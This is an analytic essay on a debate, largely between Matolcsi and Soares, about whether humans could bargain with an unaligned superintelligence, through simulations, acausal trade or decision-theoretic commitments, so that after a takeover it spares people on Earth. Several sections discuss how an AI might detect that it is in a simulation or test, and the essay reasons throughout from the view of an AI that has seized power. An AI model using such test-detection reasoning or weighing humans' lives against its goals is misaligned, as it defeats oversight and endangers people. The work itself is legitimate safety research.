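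A commenter on Matolcsi's post thought the number of possible AIs would still make the bargain unaffordable. If it takes 100 bits to specify what an unaligned superintelligence wants, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Simulating each one and paying it 10 planets would take more matter than the observable universe contains. The commenter estimated that humans who spent the whole universe could pay for 10²⁹ simulations, so an AI would put its chance of being in one of them at 1 in 10,000 and keep the planet. (The commenter took 2¹⁰⁰ to be about 10³³. It is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which makes the chance about 1 in 13 by the same reasoning.)

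Matolcsi replied that a single civilisation doesn't have to run them all. It can spin "a big quantum wheel" and trade with whichever AI comes up. An AI with one particular set of goals has about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of coming up on the wheel, but its chance of being the AI that took over was also about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The commenter had counted only the first improbability. An AI with unusual goals is equally unlikely in a simulation and in base reality, so having those goals doesn't help it tell which one it is in.

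Matolcsi thought this reply required many worlds, with the wheel landing differently in each. Another commenter believed it should work even without a multiverse or simulations, if the AI is roughly updateless and starts from reasonable probabilities. Matolcsi deferred to them. The inequality supports the commenter because it contains only probabilities. A ticket that pays out in one case in 2¹⁰⁰ can be worth its price if the buyer also has to pay in only one case in 2¹⁰⁰.

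For the same reason, it doesn't matter much if a small sample misses some types by chance. If there are 100 equally common types and the civilisation runs only 100 histories, about 37 types will not come up. But an AI that has taken over is in a world where nobody drew a sample, so it cannot find out whether its type was one of the 37. An AI with a linear goal cares only about how often its type would come up on average.

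### What an AI can infer from its own goals

Matolcsi thinks Soares's objection makes no sense once the proposal is put in terms of simulations. He thinks the variety of goals is then irrelevant, because the AI only has to believe that it is more likely than not to be in a simulation run by humans. But an AI can use its knowledge of its own goals as evidence about whether it is in a simulation.

Suppose humans win with probability 0.1 and then carry out 1,000 sampled runs. An AI that ignores its own goals should put the odds of being in a run rather than base reality at 100 to 0.9, or more than 99%. Now suppose the AI considers that it wants obelisks, and that obelisk-builders take control in a tenth of the worlds humans lose but in only one sampled run in 10,000. Its odds are then p × 1,000 × sᵢ to (1 − p) × qᵢ, which is 0.01 to 0.09, so it should think there is only a 10% chance that it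 is in a simulation. The simulation version of the offer therefore depends on the match between sᵢ and qᵢ just as much as the acausal version does.

To reason this way, the AI would need to know something about how the two fractions compare. If it has no grounds for thinking that its goal is rarer in the runs than outside them, the goal gives it no evidence about where it is, and its estimate goes back up to 99%. It doesn't need to know how common its goal is in either place, because only the ratio matters.

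### How far off the sample may be

The sample need not be accurate if the fund is large. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest ratio of sᵢ to qᵢ at which type i still gains by sparing Earth:

sᵢ/qᵢ > (1 − p)c / (pB(a − b)).

If p = 0.1, c = 1, the fund is 90 planets, and the reward depends perfectly on what the AI does (so a − b = 1), then the right-hand side is 0.9/9 = 0.1. A type can therefore be undersampled almost tenfold and still do better by complying. For example, if obelisk-builders take over 10% of lost worlds, they will comply as long as they make up more than 1% of the runs. The table gives the lowest ratio for other funds and for weaker dependence, with p and c unchanged.

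| Total fund | Dependence of 1 | Dependence of 0.5 | Dependence of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 planets | above 0.9 | above 1.8 | above 9 |
| 90 planets | above 0.1 | above 0.2 | above 1 |
| 900 planets | above 0.01 | above 0.02 | above 0.1 |

Where the ratio is 1 or more, a type has to be more common in the runs than in the lost worlds. The civilisation can arrange this for some types but not all, since the fractions must add up to 1. The two kinds of error also multiply. If the civilisation undersamples a type tenfold and judges its conduct with a dependence of only 0.5, it needs a fund of more than 180 planets, twenty times the 9 needed without errors.

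Matolcsi would leave the size of the fund to the descendants. They would estimate how likely humanity had been to fail, then choose the number of simulations and the payments to make the offer attractive by a wide margin. They could allow for bad sampling in the same way. A mistake about one type of AI doesn't affect the offer to the others, because each AI is paid for its own conduct. If the runs badly underrepresent the AIs that take over in a fifth of the worlds where humanity fails, only people in those worlds lose their protection.

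However large the fund, an AI has no reason to comply if its type is never simulated, and Matolcsi would leave one type out on purpose. He holds that nobody should create a being that will not eventually be glad to have existed. Suppose an AI is constantly miserable but wants to go on living so that it can fill the universe with paperclips. Humans who followed his rule would never simulate it. If such an AI took over our world, it could infer from its misery that it was in base reality, and then kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely and would rather run the risk than break the rule. There may also be AIs whose goals the civilisation could not ethically fund, and if it found no acceptable substitute, they would have no reason to comply either.

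### When a model of the wrong AI will do

One commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that the civilisation doesn't have to model the right AI. The commenter imagined trying to resurrect a particular person by generating a random file from quantum noise. The chance of getting that person is minute, but people in a vast number of other branches are making similar attempts, and one of them will produce that person. If everyone agrees to trade resurrections, each person comes back somewhere. In the same way, a civilisation that tries to model the AI from one lost branch and gets it wrong will have correctly modelled the AI from another, and some other civilisation's mistaken attempt will match the first AI.

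The commenter concluded that only the overall chance of alignment matters. They put this chance at about 10%, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested giving unaligned AIs ten planets of paperclips for every planet left to humans. Ten planets satisfies the inequality, which requires more than nine when p is 0.1.

The argument works if the mistakes balance, so that each type gains as many runs from failed attempts to model other AIs as it loses when attempts to model it fail. Suppose half the lost worlds go to paperclip maximisers and half to obelisk-builders, and one model in five comes out as the other type. The runs are still split half and half, so neither type is worse off. Now suppose paperclip maximisers win 90% of lost worlds and obelisk-builders 10%, with the same error rate. Paperclip maximisers then make up 74% of the runs (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and obelisk-builders 26%. The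 ratio of the paperclip maximisers' share of runs to their share of lost worlds is 0.74/0.9, or about 0.82. That is enough if the fund is 90 planets, but a fund of 10 requires a ratio above 0.9, so the commenter's ten-for-one offer would fail with paperclip maximisers.

To be useful, a wrong model must also describe an AI that exists. Nearly every random file describes nobody, and a careless simulation might similarly produce AIs that no real society would build. Planets set aside for those AIs protect no one. If such AIs make up 90% of the sample, the real types get only a tenth of their proper share, and a fund of 90 planets is no longer enough.

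Even a simulated AI with the goals of a real one may not help if it makes decisions differently. If a simulated paperclip maximiser reasons in a way no real one does, then a real one that reasons logically gains nothing by sparing Earth, because its choice has no bearing on what the simulated one does. This is true even if paperclip maximisers are well represented in the simulations. So the commenter is right that errors about which AI came from which branch can cancel out, but only if the errors balance and the simulated AIs behave like AIs that really occur.

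### One fund for every goal

The cancellation also requires the civilisation to reward each type of AI for that type's own conduct. Survivors who devoted some stars to a mixture of plausible goals, as Soares suggested, could make the number of stars depend on how AIs behave in general. This would be simpler than tracking each goal separately, but it would greatly weaken the incentive.

Suppose there are 100 equally common types. For each type that would spare Earth, the civilisation releases a hundredth of the fund and divides it equally among all 100 goals. A type that decides by itself to spare Earth releases B/100 but receives only B/10,000, because 99% of what it earns goes to other goals. It still bears the whole cost of its restraint, one planet in each lost world that it controls. With p = 0.1, sparing Earth is the better policy for it only when

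0.1 × B/10,000 > 0.9 × 1/100,

which requires a fund of more than 900 planets. If the civilisation paid each type for its own conduct, the type would receive the full B/100, and any fund above 9 planets would do.

A pooled fund of just over 9 planets is also enough if all the types are certain to choose alike. Each type's decision then settles whether the civilisation releases the whole fund or none of it, and a hundredth of the whole fund is as good as a separate payment. Between these extremes, the fund needed depends on how strongly the types' choices are correlated. If one type's sparing Earth raises the chance that each other type does so by r, the fund must exceed 900/(1 + 99r) planets. That is about 450 planets if r is 0.01, 83 if r is 0.1, and 18 if r is 0.5. Even a moderate correlation makes the required fund much smaller, but separate payments work without any correlation between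 types.

A pool could have an advantage if one object satisfied several goals at once, as in Matolcsi's example of things that are both paperclips and corkscrews. Planets don't work this way, because matter that one AI uses for paperclips is unavailable to an AI that wants something else.

### Cooperation without simulations

An earlier proposal relies entirely on correlated choice. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers agents who are too far apart ever to affect one another and who want different things, but who think about decisions in similar ways. The agents don't simulate one another. Each agent helps promote the values of distant strangers because doing so is evidence that agents who reason like it are helping too.

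Oesterheld introduces the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply without talking to each other. Each person who cooperates earns $2 for every other player, while each person who defects earns $5 for themselves. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Whatever the others do, a player is $5 better off defecting, so a player who considers only what their own reply causes will defect. But if a player's cooperation raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by r, as in the pooled fund, then cooperating brings in an average of 38r dollars and gives up $5. It is worthwhile when r is above about 0.13.

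The number of participants cancels out, much as the number of goals did above. Oesterheld imagines n agents in identical positions. Each can produce a benefit u for its own values, or a benefit v for each of k agents chosen at random. If all the agents decide alike and help, each has a k/n chance of receiving v from each of n helpers, for an expected benefit of kv. Helping is better whenever kv is greater than u, regardless of n. A larger population makes each agent less likely to be chosen by any one helper, but it contains proportionally more helpers.

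The argument therefore replaces simulation with the assumption that the agents' decisions are correlated even though their values differ. Oesterheld does not claim that such correlations are usually strong. If he received Hofstadter's letter, he would not treat his reply as near-conclusive evidence of what the others did. He also thinks the conditions for this kind of cooperation rarely hold between people on Earth, who tend to know too much about one another. In one of his examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's choice is then no longer evidence about what the others will do, so the reason to cooperate disappears.

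A superintelligence in a pooled deal might be in the same position as that player. If it could work out independently what the other goal types would do, its own restraint would give it no further evidence about them, and it would go back to wanting a fund of 900 planets. Oesterheld thinks updateless agents avoid this, because learning what the others will do does not change their policy. Under Matolcsi's scheme, even knowing everything about the other types would not change the AI's incentive, because what they do does not affect what it receives.

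Oesterheld's agents also need to know something about what the others want, and they must infer this from theory. He argues that we have at least weak evidence about it, and looks for that evidence mainly in biological and cultural evolution. If an agent is very uncertain what a set of values contains, those values will influence its decisions less, even if it gives them a high weight, so an unusual goal could get very little help. Matolcsi's civilisation would discover unusual goals by running the process that creates them, and would reward them in proportion to how often they appeared.

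The agents must then settle the terms without communicating. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three players who own some strawberry and vanilla cakes. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes them equally. Infinitely many ways of redistributing the cakes would make all three better off, but each player has to post their cakes before seeing what the others send. Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the players' utility functions. They still have to arrive at the same weights independently, and a utility function has no natural scale that would make one set of weights the obvious choice. In Matolcsi's scheme, the civilisation sets a price, although an AI that has taken over still has to guess it.

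Both approaches work most easily with goals that add up across worlds. Oesterheld gives the example of an agent that wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, to exist somewhere in the multiverse. A second proof is worth nothing to it. If the civilisation making the deal offered this agent a proof in return for sparing Earth, the offer would be worthless whenever the agent expected someone else to find one anyway.

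According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this work, the idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, and the centre, which published Oesterheld's paper, no longer treats it as a research priority. Treutlein developed it mathematically in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), where agents belong to types similar to the goal types above. Each agent bargains with incomplete information, knowing its own type but having only probabilities for the others. It judges an action by the expected utility given that its own type takes that action, so the action counts as evidence about what the other types do.

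A proof in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that this evidence can be enough to sustain a deal. It uses a fallback chosen so that no type can do better when all the others play the fallback than it does under the deal. Treutlein then constructs beliefs under which any type that departs from the deal should expect all the others to play the fallback, so no type gains by departing.

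In the simple case of a pooled fund, suppose the deal is that all 100 types spare Earth, the fallback is that none of them does, and the fund is 10 planets. Under the deal, each type expects to gain 0.1 × 10/100 planets and lose 0.9 × 1/100, a net gain of 0.001 planets. If the others follow the fallback, its best option is to refuse too, which gains it nothing. So the types could keep to the deal if each believed that its own refusal would mean all the others had refused too. The proof shows that this belief is consistent with the deal, but an AI that wants paperclips would need a further reason to think that AIs with quite different goals would refuse whenever it did. Under Matolcsi's scheme, it only has to believe that someone in a world where humans won will run an AI that decides as it does, and reward that AI according to what it does.

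## Whether simulated training runs can stand in for the real AI

A civilisation can train AIs in histories that seem realistic, but it can't check which of those histories happened because it can't observe the worlds where AI took over. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that this defeats the bargain, because almost every AI in a sampled run would be one that never took over anything real. He and Matolcsi couldn't settle the matter in the thread and agreed to bet $100 on it, but Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms.

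### Guessing which civilisations died

Soares began with a calculation that favours the bargain. It assumes that for every civilisation that handles AI well, a billion fail. A successful civilisation could toss 30 coins to pick one of the billion, then spend a millionth of its resources on saving the people there. Each failed civilisation could then expect about a quadrillionth of a universe (Soares wrote "quintillion"), which is still a billion star systems.

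Soares thought the sum goes wrong because the survivor has no list of the billion civilisations to pick from. It has to pick from all the civilisations that, as far as it can tell, could have failed, and most of those never existed. Survivors who split off from our history recently would know much more about us, but he expected nearly all of them to have lost as well.

Soares compared the problem to a gas that starts in the corner of a box and then spreads out. Long afterwards, it is easy to describe an arrangement of molecules that fits the temperature and pressure, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if run backwards, as the real one would. If the corner was half the box, one bit of information is missing for each molecule, or about 6 × 10²³ bits for a mole of gas. Starting the reconstruction ten minutes earlier, when the gas was slightly more compact, hardly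 helps. By analogy, he thought simulators would have to start from the Big Bang.

Each bit of uncertainty is a factor of two. If a surviving civilisation's list of candidates is twice as long as the list of civilisations that really failed, the survivor has one bit of uncertainty, and half its rewards go to AIs that exist only in its own simulated training runs. At N bits, one reward in 2ᴺ goes to an AI that also exists outside the simulations. If only those rewards count, the fund must be 2ᴺ times larger. Without any uncertainty, the fund must exceed 9 planets when humans have a 10% chance of winning, the AI gives up one planet by sparing Earth, and the simulators judge its conduct perfectly. The table shows how quickly that figure would rise with each bit of uncertainty.

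| Bits of uncertainty | Candidates for each real civilisation | Planets the fund must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 9,200 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁶ |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | about 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰² |

The reachable universe has about 10²⁴ star systems, so at 80 bits the survivors would owe ten planets per star system. Soares thought it most likely that more than 50 bits would remain even after a survivor had used a star's worth of resources to narrow the list. At 50 bits, if one civilisation in a billion survives and gives away everything it owns, each real AI can expect about 9 × 10⁻²⁵ of a universe. That is slightly less than one star system, so Soares concluded that the survivors could not buy a star. His arithmetic is right, but the humans are asking for a planet, which a survivor could still just about buy if it gave away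 everything. Soares also found 1,000 bits quite believable, and at that level no survivor could buy anything.

### Two AIs that cannot tell where they are

Matolcsi considered what this objection would mean for an AI wondering whether it was in a simulation. If the AI could model the range of real worlds much better than the simulators could, it might recognise its own world as one of their mistakes. But he saw no reason why a young AI would be better at this than the superintelligences advising the simulators.

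Matolcsi imagined a case in which only two AIs exist. One wants paperclips and lives in base reality, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation run by aliens. They have different code, histories and worlds. A being they trust tells them that one of them is simulated, and that the simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up a simulated planet, while the real AI will get nothing for giving up a planet. Neither can tell which it is. Matolcsi expected both to give up the planet, even though the aliens never copied the real AI or offered it anything it wanted.

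Soares replied that the example depended on the trusted being, which had given the two AIs reason to treat both situations as about equally likely. A real AI would have to work out the odds for itself. If it gives weight w to being in base reality, the weight of being in a particular simulation is about w × 2⁻ᴺ, because the simulators could have run any of 2ᴺ histories and would have had to pick this one. Unless they ran an exponentially large number of simulations, the AI could be almost certain that it was in base reality.

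According to Matolcsi, Soares applied the penalty to only one side. The AI doesn't know which histories physics produces, so it must also spread its expectations about base reality over 2ᴺ candidates. In his example, civilisations align their AI half the time, and each one that succeeds runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. For every two civilisations there is then one real takeover and two simulated ones, so an AI that knows only this much should put its chance of being simulated at 2/3. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and the name of the company's head. Each fact is surprising, but equally so in a simulation and in base reality, so the AI should stay at 2/3.

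The commenter dxu defended Soares by imagining the AI as a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised reasoner that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program that describes an AI in base reality has to describe the physics and specify where in it to look. A program that describes a simulated AI must also find the simulation and look inside it. Matolcsi thought the two programs would be the same length, since one points to a planet with an AI on it and the other to a planet with a server on it. Soares answered that this would be true if the simulators had only one simulation they could run. Matolcsi felt that they were talking past each other, and the two continued in private.

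### What Soares conceded

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares called his earlier argument that simulators could not concentrate on AIs that were real enough "straightforwardly incorrect". He now thought that unaligned AIs should be willing to take the deal even if the simulators were very uncertain about which civilisations had existed, because together the AIs would control more of reality and each could expect more for itself.

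He attached two conditions. The simulations must be convincing enough that an AI cannot tell whether it is in one. The AIs must also be unable to predict any difference in values between AIs that come from physics and AIs that come from the simulators' sample. Matolcsi had already assumed this second condition in the footnote about sampling, and the cancellation of goal types depends on it.

Soares also gave a reason the uncertainty might be small to begin with. The simulators could watch the part of the universe they control for life that had evolved independently, wait until a species was about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. They would know the AI's history was real because they had observed it. He noted that there may be no such aliens, and that a civilisation spread over many galaxies may need a lot of resources to hide from them.

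Soares also thought the simulators had no need to hide. Simulators who hide would give an AI two stars in return for its giving one star to the people who made it. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers a second star. The result is the same, provided AIs can predict that such buyers exist and so keep a copy of their makers to sell. Soares had been saying for some time that a sale to nearby aliens was the most likely way for any humans to survive an AI takeover, and his concession did not change that view. He expected such a future to be strange rather than pleasant, since some buyers would have purposes of their own.

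Matolcsi accepted the idea of bargaining with unaligned AIs to save doomed aliens, but also wanted to run simulations of invented histories. An AI might find out that no friendly aliens were within reach to bargain for its humans' lives. Evidence that civilisations run simulations would still give it a reason to spare those humans.

### Eight real histories among eight thousand

The missing bits do not matter by themselves, as a small example shows. Suppose humans lose in eight worlds and win in eight others, and all sixteen carry equal weight. In the lost worlds, two AIs want paperclips, two want obelisks, two want corkscrews and two want staples. The winners can't tell which eight histories ended in a takeover. They can only list 8,000 plausible ones, 2,000 for each goal, and the list happens to include the real eight. They are therefore about 10 bits short of what they need to identify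 a real one. Each winner picks one history at random from the list, runs it, and gives the AI 10 planets if it spares its humans.

The chance that any of the eight runs reproduces a real takeover is less than 1%. Yet on average two of the runs produce a paperclip maximiser. If paperclip maximisers spare their humans, they give up two planets in the lost worlds and can expect 20 from the winners. The figures are the same for the other three goals.

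Soares's original count implies that the AI in a particular lost world would refuse the offer, because the expected number of runs that reproduce its own history is only a thousandth, which is worth a hundredth of a planet. But a paperclip maximiser also gains from paperclips made by a maximiser whose history occurs only in a simulated run. The count is therefore wrong if the maximisers in different histories respond to the offer in the same way. They have good reason to do so if none of them can tell which kind of history it is in, because they then all face the same decision.

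This example also illustrates Matolcsi's point about the penalty. Suppose an AI somehow has the list of the eight real histories and finds its own on it. The chance of being in exactly this history is 1 in 8 if it is real and 1 in 8,000 if it is in a run, so the AI should favour reality by 1,000 to 1. If it doesn't know which histories are real, it has to multiply the 1 in 8 by the chance that its history is one of the eight, which is 8 in 8,000. The result is 1 in 8,000, the same as for a run, so its history is no evidence about whether it is real or in a run.

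The goals are another matter. Suppose the winners' list is badly skewed, although the lost worlds are as before.

| Goal | Lost worlds | Histories on the list | Expected reward in planets | Cost in planets | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 2 | 5,000 | 50 | 2 | spare |
| Obelisks | 2 | 2,400 | 24 | 2 | spare |
| Corkscrews | 2 | 500 | 5 | 2 | spare |
| Staples | 2 | 100 | 1 | 2 | refuse |

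The AIs that want staples refuse, and the people in two of the eight lost worlds die. The corkscrew makers still comply, even though the winners run them only a quarter as often as they should. A reward of just over 20 planets per run would get the staple makers to comply too.

This assumes that the staple makers know about the skew, which is why Soares specified a difference the AIs could predict. The winners would correct any skew they knew about by running more histories of the underrepresented kind. So a type defects when it has noticed a skew that its simulators missed, or wrongly believes it has.

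Using nearby aliens as the sample could fail in this way. Every history would be real, so the winners would have no bits of uncertainty. But AIs built by aliens might want quite different things from AIs built by humans, and an AI with a goal typical of human-built AIs could work out that its goal would be rare among them. An invented sample with the right mixture of goals could be better for that AI.

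### An AI that knows more than its simulators

After Soares conceded, dxu gave a sharper version of the objection. If the simulators are as uncertain as Soares supposed, most of the histories they run never occur in physics. An ideal reasoner could work out which histories physics does produce. Before observing its world, it would accept that it might be in one of the invented histories. After observing it, the reasoner would see that its world was one of the real ones and that no simulator had run that exact history. It could then correctly conclude that it was not in a simulation.

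In the small case above, such a reasoner would work out the list of eight histories. The winners have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running any particular history on that list, so an AI in a lost world would nearly always find that nobody had simulated it, and would keep the planet. An AI in an invented history would know that it was in a simulated run, spare its humans and collect the reward, so the winners would give out rewards but save almost nobody.

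Dxu pointed out that the argument needs a reasoner that can tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no reasoner with limited computing power can do. It is not obvious that the ideal case is a good guide to the limited one, and dxu invited Soares or Matolcsi to explain why it might not be.

Soares partly agreed with the objection. He thought that in practice the uncertainty made it hard for even superintelligent simulators to fool a superintelligence about whether it was in base reality. If they couldn't fool it, they could get far less in a bargain, unless they used real aliens. He considered the point more or less moot, because using real aliens was always an option and the argument was ultimately about selling people to aliens anyway.

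That is too quick for anyone who doubts such aliens are within reach, and an AI could have reason to refuse the bargain without being an ideal reasoner. Suppose an AI in the small case can't identify the eight real histories but can rule out nine-tenths of the list, leaving 800 candidates that include all eight. If its own history is among the 800, it should favour reality by 10 to 1. Sparing Earth then gives it a 1/11 chance of gaining 10 planets and a 10/11 chance of losing one, so it breaks even. If it could rule out any more of the list, it would refuse.

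Soares is right that each bit doubles the resources needed for the bargain, but this applies only to bits that the AI can recover and the simulators can't. The table gives the largest advantage the AI could have over the simulators with Matolcsi's fund of a ten-millionth of the universe still being enough. It assumes that humans have a 10% chance of winning and that the simulators otherwise judge the AI's conduct perfectly.

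| What the AI loses by sparing Earth | Advantage the fund can withstand |
|---|---|
| One planet | about 53 bits |
| A year's delay, at one part in 5 billion of the universe | about 6 bits |
| A year's delay, at one part in 100 million | less than a fifth of a bit |

The first row counts one planet for each star system in the fund. If the AI loses only a planet by sparing people, the bargain can still work even if the AI is much better than its simulators at recognising reality. If sparing people also delays the AI's expansion by a year while aliens are approaching, the bargain can work only if the AI is little or no better at this than its simulators.

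### Signs of a simulation

An AI might also detect a simulation more directly. Soares argued in 2022 that it would see through any simulation that present-day humans could build. He pointed to the computing power available in the world, to markets, and to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, all of which are difficult to fake without a lot of computing power. For example, factoring a very large number can take an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. If an AI picks such a number itself and a data centre in its world returns the prime factors, something must have done that computation. Market prices likewise reflect the efforts of many people and machines, and simulators with less computing power than all of them together would have to simplify something.

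Matolcsi agrees that people with today's technology could not deceive the AI. But simulators with the resources of many galaxies could supply all the computation that happens on one planet, and he doubts that an AI could do anything computationally demanding enough to strain those resources without leaving the planet. His fallback, a real planet under an artificial sky, would pass these tests even more easily, because ordinary matter would do the computing. The AI also has no baseline to compare its findings against, because it can't tell how much computing power exists outside a simulation, or even whether the outside world has the same physics.

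Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could go further and alter what the AI senses and even what it thinks, though he isn't sure that they would have the right to. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a later proposal, has simulators delete the evidence of an outside world from mathematics and logic. The factoring test would then no longer work, because the AI couldn't trust its own arithmetic to expose the simulators.

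Soares objected that intercepting an AI's internal checks on this scale would strain the trade and come close to being a threat. This kind of concealment also weakens the dependence that the bargain needs, because the more the simulators edit an AI's thinking, the less its choice is related to that of an unedited AI.

Simulators' moral scruples could also help an AI tell whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated people to be actors from outside, or to have no experiences at all, so that nobody suffers in a simulated takeover. If the AI could notice the difference, he would use people with real experiences and give them an afterlife good enough to leave them glad to have existed. He can't replace the AI itself with an actor, and if simulators refused to create AIs with experiences, an AI that had them would know it was in base reality.

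Experiments on present-day language models could provide weak evidence about whether an AI could tell that it was in a simulation. Researchers can measure how well a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. But these tests are built by engineers with limited time and roughly the same technology as the model's makers, so spotting one is little evidence that an AI could detect a simulation built by a civilisation millions of years ahead. If a model fails to spot a test, a superintelligence might still notice the clues it missed.

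Researchers can also train the same model several times and compare the resulting systems' preferences. If these varied widely, the simulators would have more goal types to cover, but the number of types cancels out. The simulators' training runs do need to vary in the same way as the real ones. If goals depend mainly on chance events during training, simulators who copy the procedure and leave those events to chance should get about the right mixture. If goals depend mainly on choices that a particular company made, the simulators also need the right spread of companies and choices. Comparing small models could suggest which is closer to the truth for small models, but the AI that takes over may have later changed its goals in ways that no experiment has yet covered.

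### Committing while still young

Matolcsi's main answer to the problem of detection is the deadline. The AI must bind itself before it can find out whether it is in a simulation, and without running tests first. He expects it to grow more confident later that it is in base reality, because the further it spreads through space, the less believable it is that anyone would simulate so much. By then its promise will already be binding, so its confidence will make no difference to the people on Earth.

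The deadline discourages an AI from running tests, but it doesn't stop the AI from picking up evidence in passing. An AI that learns physics in order to take over the world may, by the time it has won, have a good idea of how hard its world would be to fake. Nobody can penalise it for this without penalising it for being competent. Matolcsi therefore needs the AI to make its promise after it can defeat humanity but before it can recognise base reality. He finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that no vastly superior civilisation was simulating it. That is a reason to expect a wide gap between the two abilities, although nobody has measured it.

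Ryan Greenblatt, who agreed with most of the post, pointed out in the comments that the AI's youth is also a disadvantage. The AI gives up the most to spare people during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be very good at predicting what distant civilisations would do. If it can't make such predictions, its early conduct won't depend on what the humans who won would do, and those humans, who can work this out, have no reason to reward it. Greenblatt thought that a binding and well-specified promise from humanity might get round the problem, because a young AI could simply read it, though people in other branches, or aliens, would need to make similar promises. The approach therefore needs an AI that can understand the offer but can't yet tell whether it is in a simulation.

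## Whether a superintelligence would keep a deal made with its whole class

An AI that has taken over could have two reasons to spare its humans. It may suspect that it is in a history simulated by the civilisation offering the bargain and hope that the simulators will reward it, which is reason enough under causal decision theory. Or it may be certain that it has won in base reality, where nobody will ever reward it, and spare people because that policy does best across all the ways things might have gone. The first reason should fade as the AI grows surer that its world is real. The people on Earth are then safe only if the second reason still motivates the AI, or if it irreversibly committed itself to sparing them while it was unsure.

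### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov posted in 2009, isolates the second reason. A trustworthy being that predicts people well tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the being asks the player for $100. If the coin lands heads, the being gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that this player would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the being has explained these rules and asked for the $100.

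Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, a player who pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return, whereas the traveller in the desert got a ride into town because he was the sort of person who pays.

An AI that knows it has won in base reality is in this player's position. Heads corresponds to humans keeping control, the $100 to Earth, and the $10,000 to the reward. The coin need not be fair, so weighting the two outcomes by p and 1 − p gives the inequality from the first section.

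The case for paying is that anyone who thought about the offer before the toss would want to be a payer, and would become one if they could. People who pay also do far better on average over many such offers. The case against is that the player now knows how the coin fell, and if only one world is real, nobody in it will receive the $10,000. The player also never promised to pay.

Two commenters on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* disagreed about this. One cared only about the real world, and thought that people justify acting for the sake of worlds that don't exist by appealing to a rule that agents should be consistent over time, which has no independent support. The other found this puzzling, because someone who cares about one real world knows more about it later than earlier, and so seemed to have no reason to want their earlier self to overrule their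 later self. The first commenter answered with the example of the traveller in the desert, whose incentives have changed by the time he reaches the cash machine where he is supposed to pay.

That answer explains why someone might want to commit beforehand and still see no reason to keep the commitment afterwards. It also implies that an AI with these values would bind itself to the bargain only if it saw the reason to early enough, and would otherwise keep the planet. The second commenter no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory but still preferred it to any other specific theory. They mentioned, with disapproval, that developers might build it into AIs, which would then keep using it for as long as doing so was right by the theory's own standards. An AI could therefore be updateless because of how it was made, whether or not philosophers ever agree that it should be.

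The AI doesn't have to be updateless if the worlds where humans won are as real as its own and it wants paperclips in all of them. The reward then exists somewhere, so logical decision theory is enough. Evidential decision theory, which says to choose the act that would be the best news about how things are, is also enough. Greenblatt similarly thought, in the comments, that if an AI reasons in one of these ways and has a roughly linear goal, the humans only have to predict it accurately, whether or not they simulate it.

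The deal is harder to keep if the outcome was never a matter of chance. Whether humans can align an AI may depend mostly on facts of computer science, as if the being in the thought experiment had used a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. A superintelligence might work out those facts and conclude that humans were always going to lose. To go on sparing Earth, it would have to give weight to an outcome it could now prove impossible. An agent can be updateless about events but not about mathematics, and the bargain may require both.

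### Why the number of simulations drops out

An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation avoids these puzzles. Running more simulations does not make the deal more attractive to an AI with a linear goal, however, because the number of runs cancels out, as in the first section. Suppose humans win with probability 0.1, the civilisation running the simulations offers a total reward of 100 planets, sparing Earth means giving up one planet, and the civilisation judges each AI's conduct perfectly. If it runs 1,000 histories containing this AI, the AI should put the odds of being in one of them at 100 to 0.9, or about 99%. But the reward is split across the runs, so each provides only a tenth of a planet.

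| Runs | Chance of being in a simulation | Payment per run, in planets | Expected gain from sparing Earth | Expected cost | Gain ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 10 | 53% | 10 | 5.3 | 0.47 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.0089 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 11 |

Soares made the same point with more extreme numbers. He imagined that humans survive in one branch in a billion and that the survivors run a trillion simulations, so that the AI thinks it is 1,000 times more likely to be in a simulation than not. He argued that the AI could still see which choice would produce more paperclips overall. He had misread how little the humans were asking for, and withdrew his claim that the deal was a bad one, but he was right that running more simulations doesn't change the total the survivors must offer. At one chance in a billion,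 that total is about a billion planets for Earth, or a thousandth of a planet for each of the trillion simulations.

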